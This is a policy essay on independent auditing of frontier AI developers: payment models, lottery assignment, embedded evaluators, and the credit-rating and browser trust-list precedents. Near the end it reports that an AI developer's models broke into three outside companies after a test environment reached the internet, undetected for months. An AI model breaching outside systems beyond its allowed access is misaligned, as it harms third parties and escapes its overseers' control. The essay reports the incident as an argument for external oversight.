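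Anthropic proposes a more limited role for government agencies. They could rate evaluators on published criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic describes this as a remedy for "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator.

### Payment by insurers or buyers

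Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This association was the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection companies. Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural principals for auditors because an insurer that accepts a lenient inspection may have to pay for a resulting accident.

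That incentive is limited by the most the insurer would have to pay out. Suppose a careful audit would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The audit is worth $100 million to society, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million saves only $5 million in expected claims, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of AI risks makes them much harder to insure than car accidents, and they want laws that clearly assign liability to accompany the insurance.

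Buyers could also pay for audits, especially in regulated industries such as health care. A single hospital group would struggle to fund a deep audit of a frontier developer, and each group would prefer that another paid, since all of them could use the result. A joint fund run by buyers would spread the cost. But the developer could still refuse to admit the buyers' auditor unless the buyers were important enough as customers to insist.

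### Donors and governments

METR takes no money from AI companies and depends on donors instead. Donations remove the pressure that comes with a fee, though Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes a possible network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. Evaluators with their own computers wouldn't have to rely on developers' credits. But money doesn't solve the problem that, according to the same article, organisations without a relationship with an AI company often can't get full access.

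The UK government funds its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute. In January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, at least twice as many people as METR employed. Anthropic suggests that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private auditors. Civil servants don't depend on developers for contracts, but they do need their government's support, which can weaken when ministers want to attract AI investment.

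Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any of these payment models yet because there is so little evidence, and call for research on how well the models work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked every frontier developer to permanently embed a team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

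Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

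These terms help with access and publication, but they don't transfer any of the three powers. Reuters noted experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic also decides each evaluator's tier, and it said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. A developer could reward a favorable report with promotion to a higher tier, whether or not Anthropic intends to.

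Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. Giving each of the six companies in the White House accord a team that size would take 36 people, most of METR's staff.

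Zvi Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent, but he argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it hasn't fully held up in practice, because companies with intellectual property to protect aren't giving evaluators everything an employee would see.

A government could let evaluators keep working inside AI companies but take control of their access away from the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked for advice on requiring frontier companies to host a state-designated verifier, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). If the state also assigned the verifier and barred the company from removing it, this would be much closer to bank supervision. But the evaluators would need to rotate, because people who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff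 do.

### Why the United States never assigned credit ratings

Congress nearly stopped companies from choosing the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into complex securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one.

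In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board to assign a rating agency for each security's initial rating. The SEC would have overseen the board, and investor representatives would have held a majority of its seats. The board could have used a lottery or a rota but could not have considered the issuer's preference. It would have reviewed each agency's performance every year. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought additional ratings from agencies of its choice.

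The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with section 939F, which ordered the SEC to study the idea. The study had to cover the conflicts of interest that arise when issuers or subscribers pay for ratings, other ways of paying agencies, and how to measure the accuracy of ratings. It also had to cover how an assignment system could set and collect fees, and whether assignment would create constitutional problems or make investors think the government stood behind the ratings. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The Senate's version was the default unless the SEC found a better one.

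The SEC staff study, published in December 2012, compared the Senate's plan with alternatives such as an agency owned by investors, and with an existing rule that lets agencies that were not hired see an issuer's information and publish their own ratings. Supporters of assignment argued that it would end ratings shopping and give smaller agencies a chance. Opponents replied that it could send complex securities to agencies with little relevant experience, weaken the incentive to produce better ratings, and encourage investors to rely on ratings uncritically. The staff did not endorse any system and recommended a public roundtable. The SEC held it in May 2013, and participants disagreed there too.

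The SEC never adopted assignment, so the episode didn't test whether it works. In 2014, the SEC issued other rules, including one that keeps sales and marketing considerations out of the rating process. Section 939F had made this outcome easy because it set a deadline for the study but not for a decision, and it let the SEC judge whether a new system was necessary. The crisis was also less immediate by 2013. The episode suggests that legislators who want assigned AI auditors should write the assignment into the law itself, since a recommendation to "consider" it, like California's, can easily end in another study.

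### An example with five developers and four auditors

Suppose a law creates a fund to pay for yearly audits of five frontier developers. The developers spend $60 billion, $50 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion on AI infrastructure. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05% of that spending, each developer pays the fund between $10 million and $30 million, for a total of $100 million. Four auditors qualify, including Northgate with its 25 staff.

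Each audit needs ten people for six months, which costs $3 million at $600,000 per person per year, including overheads. Secure facilities, management and a margin for the auditor add $1 million, and the fund allows another $1 million for computing. Five audits at $5 million each cost $25 million. Repeating a sample of the tests and running the fund might take another $10 million, which leaves $65 million in the fund. In this example, a levy of less than 0.02% would cover the audits, so the main constraint is finding qualified people rather than money.

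A fixed fee gives auditors a reason to run fewer tests, because they keep whatever they don't spend. Computing is an obvious place to save, so the fund should repay it at cost, up to a limit, and use the fixed fee only for staff time. The fund would still need repeat tests to catch auditors who did too little.

#### The draw

If the fund drew an auditor separately for each developer, there would be a 41% chance that one auditor got at least three of the five audits. Three simultaneous audits would need 30 people, which is more than Northgate employs, though it could just manage two. The fund could instead assign each auditor one developer, then draw the auditor for the fifth from those with enough spare staff.

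The developers also must not be able to reject an auditor without a good reason. If one of the four auditors is lenient and a developer knows which, a single draw gives the developer a 25% chance of getting it. If the developer can refuse one auditor and draw again from the other three, the chance rises to 50%, and with two refusals to 75%. A few refusals would therefore restore most of the control that the lottery was meant to remove. The fund should rule on objections itself and accept them only for a documented conflict of interest.

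#### Expertise

Suppose three of the developers have models that might help someone make a biological weapon, and only two of the auditors can lead that kind of assessment. One of the two must take at least two of these audits. If either auditor recently employed someone who helped design one developer's safeguards, it can't audit that developer, so the draw for that developer has only one possible result.

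The fund could draw a lead auditor at random and let it subcontract the biology to a specialist, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit firms that lack some of the necessary skills. The same specialist might then work on all three audits, and the lottery would do little to stop its mistakes from affecting all three reports.

#### Confidentiality and workload

Suppose the fund assigns auditors for two years at a time and never repeats a pairing. After eight years, all four auditors would have worked inside all five competing companies. Each developer would reasonably worry that what Northgate learned about its training methods would reach a rival, even by accident. The fund could require auditors to read the most sensitive material only on the developer's premises and make individual staff wait before auditing a competitor. With ten people on each team, Northgate could soon run short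 of staff allowed to take the next assignment.

Longer terms would reduce both the leaks and the time auditors spend learning about a new company, but they would bring back some of the familiarity that rotation is supposed to prevent. Incidents would further strain the schedule, because if two developers had serious ones in the same month, the fund would have to pull people off planned audits or keep a team in reserve.

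### The case against assignment, and the replies

Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the incentive to innovate. An auditor that invents a better test for dangerous behaviour gets no more work than one that repeats last year's. This is a serious drawback in a field whose methods are still poor. But Scholl doesn't think an open market would do better, and expects auditors competing for clients to offer the minimum the rules allow, as quickly and cheaply as possible. The studies of credit ratings and vehicle inspections give this some support. Assignment would therefore remove an incentive that often makes audits worse.

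Choosing auditors by lottery can still give them a reason to do good work. Under Anthropic's proposal, an auditor would have to earn a high rating to enter the draw. A fund could also give the highest-rated auditors more chances of being drawn, much as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings. But auditors are hard to rate. Judging them by the rigour of their public reasoning could reward good writing over good detection, and developers' redactions would hide much of that reasoning. Checking whether they find planted faults would be a better test, at least for the parts of an audit that involve running tests on a model.

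While there are so few auditors, a stronger objection to assigning them by lottery is that it ignores how well an auditor suits a particular developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators can currently choose the assessments from which they expect to learn most. A developer with an unusual system can also look for an auditor who understands it. Officials could instead assign auditors by expertise, but they could use that discretion to favour or punish a company. The best compromise is to draw lots among auditors qualified to assess the particular risk, although this only works where there are several.

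Developers may also cooperate less with an auditor they didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. An assigned auditor would need a legal right to records and interviews. The developer could still hire its own auditor for advice, as issuers could have bought extra ratings under the Senate's plan.

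The body that assigns auditors could still be captured. Five developers that now have to influence several auditors separately could focus on that one body, and a hostile government could use it to send the harshest auditor to a company it disliked. A public draw under published rules would make both harder, since nobody decides the result. But anyone who wanted to sway the draw could still try to influence the entry requirements to keep strict auditors out. Anthropic's safeguards for the agency that would enforce its framework, which include treating developers consistently and allowing fast judicial review, would also help here, provided that rejected auditors could use them too.

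These objections are weakest for mandatory audits of the most dangerous models, where a lenient verdict could do the most harm and developers have the most reason to want one. Even Fathom, the main advocate of competing verifiers, accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification. A government could start by assigning auditors to the few developers of these models and letting other companies hire their own, with fixed terms and public notice of any dismissal.

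## Who keeps the list, and how far the browser precedent fits AI

Someone has to decide which AI auditors qualify, no matter who pays them and assigns their work. Whoever decides will have their own interests, as browser makers do.

### The browser makers' conflicts of interest

Google runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services. It also writes Chrome's rules for competing authorities and can remove them from Chrome's list. Mozilla doesn't sell certificates, but it has drawn most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. If Google Trust Services broke the rules badly, Mozilla would have to judge a company it depends on.

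*ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023), a statement by European Signature Dialog, a group of leading European certificate authorities, describes browser makers as both competitors and regulators. The group accuses them of abusing this position by pushing to cut the maximum life of website certificates from 13 months to 90 days despite widespread opposition. Shorter lives improve security because a stolen certificate does less damage if it expires sooner. But they also suit certificate authorities that have automated their renewals, including Google's.

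A private motive is less likely when several browser makers remove the same authority, as they did with Entrust. But Google and Mozilla have a financial tie, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between financially independent companies.

### The dispute over Article 45

European governments tried to take some of this power away from browser makers. The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 created qualified website certificates, which state the legal identity of a website's owner. Only authorities under government supervision can issue them, and each member state keeps a trusted list of those authorities. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that few websites adopted the certificates. By 2020, the major browsers had dropped the green address bars and similar signs that marked websites with a verified owner, after contested studies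 found that users gained little from them.

In June 2021, the European Commission proposed a revision of eIDAS. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity. The dispute escalated in late 2023, after a draft from the final negotiations leaked.

#### The case against

Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU’s eIDAS Regulation* (2023) warned that browsers might have to accept certificate authorities they had refused or removed. One member state's mistake would then expose people across the EU. The draft article also barred any mandatory requirements beyond those in the law. Browser makers had once imposed Certificate Transparency as a safeguard, but under the draft they would have needed a standards body's permission to impose new ones. A government supervisor could also have ordered a browser maker to restore an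 authority it had suspended.

More than 300 security experts signed a separate letter, and the number later passed 500. The Record reported that both letters described the ban on extra requirements as an unintended upper limit on security. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that Article 45 could hold back web security for decades. The Internet Governance Project (2023), a research group, objected that the article moved the decision about whom to trust from browsers to governments.

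Governments can have bad motives too. A government that controls a certificate authority could use false certificates to read its citizens' messages. Mozilla's *Root Inclusion Considerations* therefore counts it against an authority if its government has used the authority's certificates to intercept communications, or has forced people to install a state root certificate.

#### The case for

European Signature Dialog replied that qualified authorities already passed regular audits and answered to national supervisors. It said browser makers that wanted stricter rules could propose them to ETSI, where other interested parties would have a say. It added that a browser maker's mistake could affect everyone in the EU, and that authorities had no recourse against it. "Right now, the browsers just do what they want," the group wrote. Its members sell qualified certificates, so they stood to gain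 from the law.

The complaint about recourse was fair. But Mozilla's brief exemption for DigiNotar's Dutch government certificates had shown the risk of deferring to a government.

#### The outcome

The final law, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and keeps the ban on extra mandatory requirements. A browser maker may take precautionary measures only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. It must explain its concerns in writing to the Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

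Negotiators changed one of the law's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) at the last minute, according to the campaign site Last Chance for eIDAS (2023). The final recital leaves browser makers free to decide how to secure websites, confirm domain names and encrypt traffic, so the governments' victory may be smaller than it looks. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission likewise says that browsers must support the certificates solely to display the owner's identity. A recital can guide courts but can't override the law's articles, so the ban on extra requirements could still cause disputes.

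Technical standards have since separated the two jobs. Dikshit and colleagues explain that a qualified certificate can secure the connection only if its issuer is on both the browser's list and a national one. Alternatively, a website can secure the connection with an ordinary certificate and use a separate qualified certificate to identify its owner. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts these standards from 6 January 2027. Mozilla added code to Firefox 146 to check both forms (*extend 1-QWAC API to also be able to verify 2-QWAC certificate chains*).

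Under this compromise, governments decide who can vouch for a website's owner, while browser makers still decide who can secure the connection. Authority over AI auditors could be divided similarly, with the state deciding who may lawfully carry out a required audit and insurers and buyers free to keep stricter lists of their own. A law that forced insurers and buyers to accept every licensed auditor would prevent them from setting standards above the legal minimum.

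### Who could keep a list of AI auditors

Each possible list keeper has its own weakness.

| List keeper | Who could press it | What they could press it to do |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | The governor, legislators and local AI companies | Write loose criteria to please an important local industry |
| Federal department | The president's allies and the largest developers | Refuse capable critics or license a compliant firm |
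| Accreditation body | The auditors that pay its fees | Pass weak applicants and avoid suspending big clients |
| Evaluators' association | Its own members | Keep out newcomers and protect colleagues |
| AI companies | Their own managers and investors | Leave out strict auditors |

California's Government Operations Agency has legal authority, but it answers to a governor who may want AI companies to stay in the state. It must also consult engineers from those companies when it writes its criteria for designating auditors.

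The FRONTIER Act would place the licensing official in the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. The official would serve an administration in which some officials have distrusted leading evaluators, and could interpret the bill's independence requirement more strictly for unwelcome applicants than for favoured ones.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, welcomes the limits on the Commerce Department's role. The department would set the licensing criteria and leave assessments to private specialists, intervening only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for officials to interfere with a particular audit, but they would still control who could carry one out.

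The opinion newsletter amuse on X says the government should give rejected applicants its reasons in writing. Mozilla has no such duty, but a certificate authority that Mozilla rejects can still apply to Apple, Google and Microsoft. An auditor that fails to get the only federal licence has nowhere else to apply, so it has a stronger claim to an explanation.

Accreditation bodies know how to check competence and are further from politics. The auditors they accredit pay them fees, which gives them a reason to keep those auditors happy, although accreditation bodies in other countries review their work. An accreditation body also can't make anyone use an accredited auditor unless a law or contract requires it.

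An association such as the AI Evaluator Forum would understand the technical work best. But the field is so small that many of those judging an applicant would be its rivals or former colleagues. If the association ran the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the "auditor of auditors" they also propose would be an essential check on it.

AI companies are the worst choice to keep the list. Under the White House accord, each company already decides which auditors are good enough to assess it, so its conflict of interest affects every decision. A public body is the best available list keeper for mandatory audits, provided it publishes its reasons and lets an accreditor check auditors' technical competence. Its political conflicts will affect fewer decisions, and courts and legislators can examine them.

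### The argument from the browser precedent

Supporters of trust lists for AI auditors can argue from the browsers' record:

1. Browser makers disciplined certificate authorities, even though websites pay the authorities that vouch for them.
2. They succeeded because they controlled access to users, the evidence was public, outsiders could check failures, and websites could switch to other authorities.
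3. AI auditing has these four conditions or can get them.
4. Therefore, the keeper of a list of AI auditors can discipline them too.

The first premise is mostly true, because browser makers have removed even some of the largest authorities. It is harder to know how much the threat of removal improved other authorities, because public certificate logs and automation arrived in the same period. The threat also didn't prevent eMudhra's failure.

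#### Control over access

Browser makers can enforce the removal of a certificate authority at once through their own software, whether or not the authority and its customers agree. Removing an AI auditor from a list has an effect only where a law, a buyer or an insurer requires a listed auditor, because the removal doesn't itself stop any AI system from working.

The effect of removal would therefore vary widely. From 2029, an auditor that California removes from its register will no longer be able to carry out covered audits, but one that loses its designation under SB 813 will still be able to work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a very large developer that failed to retain a licensed auditor could face fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply. At the maximum rate, a year's fines would total $365 million, which is serious for a developer near the bill's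 revenue threshold of $5 billion over three years but affordable for one that spends $60 billion a year on infrastructure.

Without a legal duty, buyers would have to press AI suppliers to use listed auditors. A hospital group could require its AI supplier to hold a current audit from a listed auditor, and to replace the audit within 90 days if the auditor lost its listing. But one hospital group has little influence over a frontier developer. The large cloud platforms that distribute AI models are closer to a browser's position, but several of their owners also build or invest in AI.

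#### Public evidence

Certificate logs are public, but much of the evidence behind an AI audit is secret. The FRONTIER Act would open up some of it by requiring developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. The Under Secretary would review any redaction that federal or participating state officials considered too broad. But the reports and supporting material given to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Outsiders could see more than they do now, but they still couldn't repeat the work from public records the way Youfu Zhang did with Fina's certificates.

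#### Failures that outsiders can check

A website certificate makes a narrow claim that outsiders can often prove wrong, but no comparable test can show that an auditor was wrong to call a developer's safeguards adequate. Repeating an auditor's tests exposes invented results much more easily than poor judgement, and list keepers would need better evaluation methods to detect both equally well. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

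#### Substitutes

Websites can buy equivalent certificates from many authorities, and websites with automated systems can switch quickly. A developer that loses its AI auditor has to find another with the right expertise, agree on terms and give it access to confidential systems.

So the third premise is only partly true. Legislators could provide the control over access and some of the public evidence fairly soon. Better ways to check audits and more auditors will take longer, and a list keeper can't create either just by writing rules.

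### Is an AI auditor like a certificate authority or its auditor?

An AI auditor is like a certificate authority in that relying parties accept its word because it is on a list, and the organisation it vouches for usually pays it. But a certificate authority's main task is to check a simple fact, such as who controls a domain name, and it often does so automatically.

An AI auditor's work is much more like that of the accountants and other firms that audit certificate authorities. Both kinds of auditor examine an organisation's controls over a period, rely on samples and confidential records, and exercise judgement. In this comparison, the AI developer corresponds to the certificate authority.

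Browser makers have been far tougher on certificate authorities than on the authorities' auditors. Mozilla could be lenient with auditors because it could also rely on public logs and incident reports, and could remove the authorities themselves.

The keeper of a list of AI auditors may have none of these. It would be relying on auditors, the party that browser makers found hardest to discipline, and would have less evidence against them. Removals of certificate authorities show that a list keeper can act when it has good evidence and control over access, but not that it can detect a careless auditor. To do that, keepers of AI auditor lists would need to repeat tests and inspect working papers themselves.

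### When removing an auditor causes a shortage

Suppose four qualified auditors share 20 audits a year. The largest does eight, or 40%, and the others do four each. Each smaller firm has enough spare staff for one more audit. If the list keeper removes the largest firm for inventing results, the others can take over three of its eight audits, leaving five developers without an auditor.

If the remaining firms grew by 25% a year, their capacity would rise from 15 audits to about 19 after one year and 23 after two, so the shortage would last more than a year. If the list keeper also had to remove a second firm at the start, the two left could do only ten of the 20 audits.

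A large auditor has less to fear from removal if it knows the list keeper is reluctant to remove it. If a lenient audit is worth $2 million to the auditor and has a 5% chance of being detected, the threatened loss must be $40 million to deter it, assuming detection always leads to removal. If the list keeper removes the auditor only one time in four after catching it, the loss must be $160 million.

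#### Arthur Andersen

Financial regulators faced the same problem after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2002, US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it. Clients had already begun to leave, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

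Scholl cites Andersen's loss of clients as an example of how reputation is supposed to punish a bad auditor, but adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they fear further consolidation. In 2005, for example, KPMG admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters, and US prosecutors let it avoid a criminal conviction by paying $456 million and accepting outside monitoring. A conviction could have reduced the four remaining large firms to three.

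AI auditing has fewer firms it could do without, so list keepers will probably face the same temptation sooner. This can happen even if no firm is very large, because one firm may be the only qualified auditor for a particular risk, such as biological weapons.

#### How to keep removal possible

Removing an auditor is less disruptive when the others have spare capacity. If *n* firms share the work equally and one is removed, each of the others must be able to take on 1/(*n* − 1) more work to cover its audits. That is a third more with four firms, a quarter with five and a ninth with ten. For example, five firms that each do four audits and have room for a fifth could lose any one firm without a shortage. But idle staff cost money, so competing auditors are unlikely to keep enough of them unless someone pays for the reserve, perhaps through a pooled fund.

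Barring only the team responsible, or only the firm's work on one type of risk, also preserves capacity. If the list keeper has to remove the whole firm, it can let employees who did nothing wrong join other auditors. In the example, if half of the largest firm's staff moved and remained equally productive, their new employers could do four more audits, and the shortage would fall from five audits to one.

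amuse on X suggests publishing auditors' waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one auditor to the next, so that switching doesn't mean repeating a year's work. Published waiting times would warn the list keeper of a shortage before it had to remove anyone. Transferable evidence would help most when an auditor closes or loses its listing for an unrelated reason. It would help least after fraud, when the new auditor couldn't trust the old one's files.

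### The yearly market review

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the market for licensed auditors. The reports would cover capacity, barriers to entry and threats to the auditors' independence from AI companies, and would recommend changes to protect that independence.

amuse on X calls this review "useful and late", because studying a concentrated market is no substitute for building capacity first. The timing isn't quite that bad. The first report would be due a year after enactment. If officials issued the licensing rules at their deadline of 180 days and granted a licence at once, the largest developers would have to hire an auditor about 18 months after enactment. Congress would therefore have about six months to respond to the first report.

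However, six months is too short to train many auditors, and the first report might cover only one or two licensed firms. The review also wouldn't cover auditors who do only the yearly compliance audits, because they don't need a licence. These audits would begin around the time of the first report and might compete for the same specialists.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic about the supply of auditors. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. New demand would probably attract more firms. But Freedman and Hadfield say that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Auditors would have to hire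 many people from those companies, which would create conflicts of interest over past employers and shares.

### Regulatory markets and their critics

The FRONTIER Act draws on regulatory markets, a broader idea that Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In this model, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains, a government sets safety standards and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. The regulators compete for clients and can lose their licences if they fail to achieve the required outcomes.

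The aim is to let specialists find better or cheaper ways to reach a goal that elected officials have chosen. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on its clients. In Fathom's version, developers opt in to verification to gain "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifiers.

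Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued in the magazine Transformer that this separation would "insulate the facts" about AI safety from political decisions about what to do. Scholl replied, also in Transformer, that evidence of vaccines' safety hasn't protected them from politics, and that Freedman offers no way to protect AI testing either. The government would still write the standards and license the verifiers, so political pressure could affect who establishes the facts.

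Scholl also criticises the incentives in Fathom's plan, because the verifier's main sanction would be to refuse or drop a client, which would cut its own income. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar choice before 2008, when any penalty for leniency would come years later and wouldn't threaten their survival. Even a major failure can bring an auditor only a small penalty. Scholl notes that an accounting firm for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine.

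Verifiers also cannot always count on customers to demand strict audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building. But some buyers of AI might prefer a developer that spends less on compliance and more on features, since other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

Freedman and Hadfield's case is strong when they compare independent verification with what exists now. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI reported a similar incident. No independent institution would have found them if the company had stayed silent. Even a verifier that wanted to keep its client might have asked to see those records sooner.

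Scholl's argument shows that much depends on whether the government would really revoke a licence. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rules are strict on paper, but an Under Secretary with only two or three licensed firms would have good reason not to use them. Scholl doesn't show that licensed verifiers would be worse than self-assessment, and proposes no alternative in the article.

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risked their own money on each assessment. An insurer could keep its own list of auditors and drop one whose reports led to expensive claims, without waiting for the government. But because the policy's limit caps what the insurer pays, it would have more reason to keep a strict list for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.
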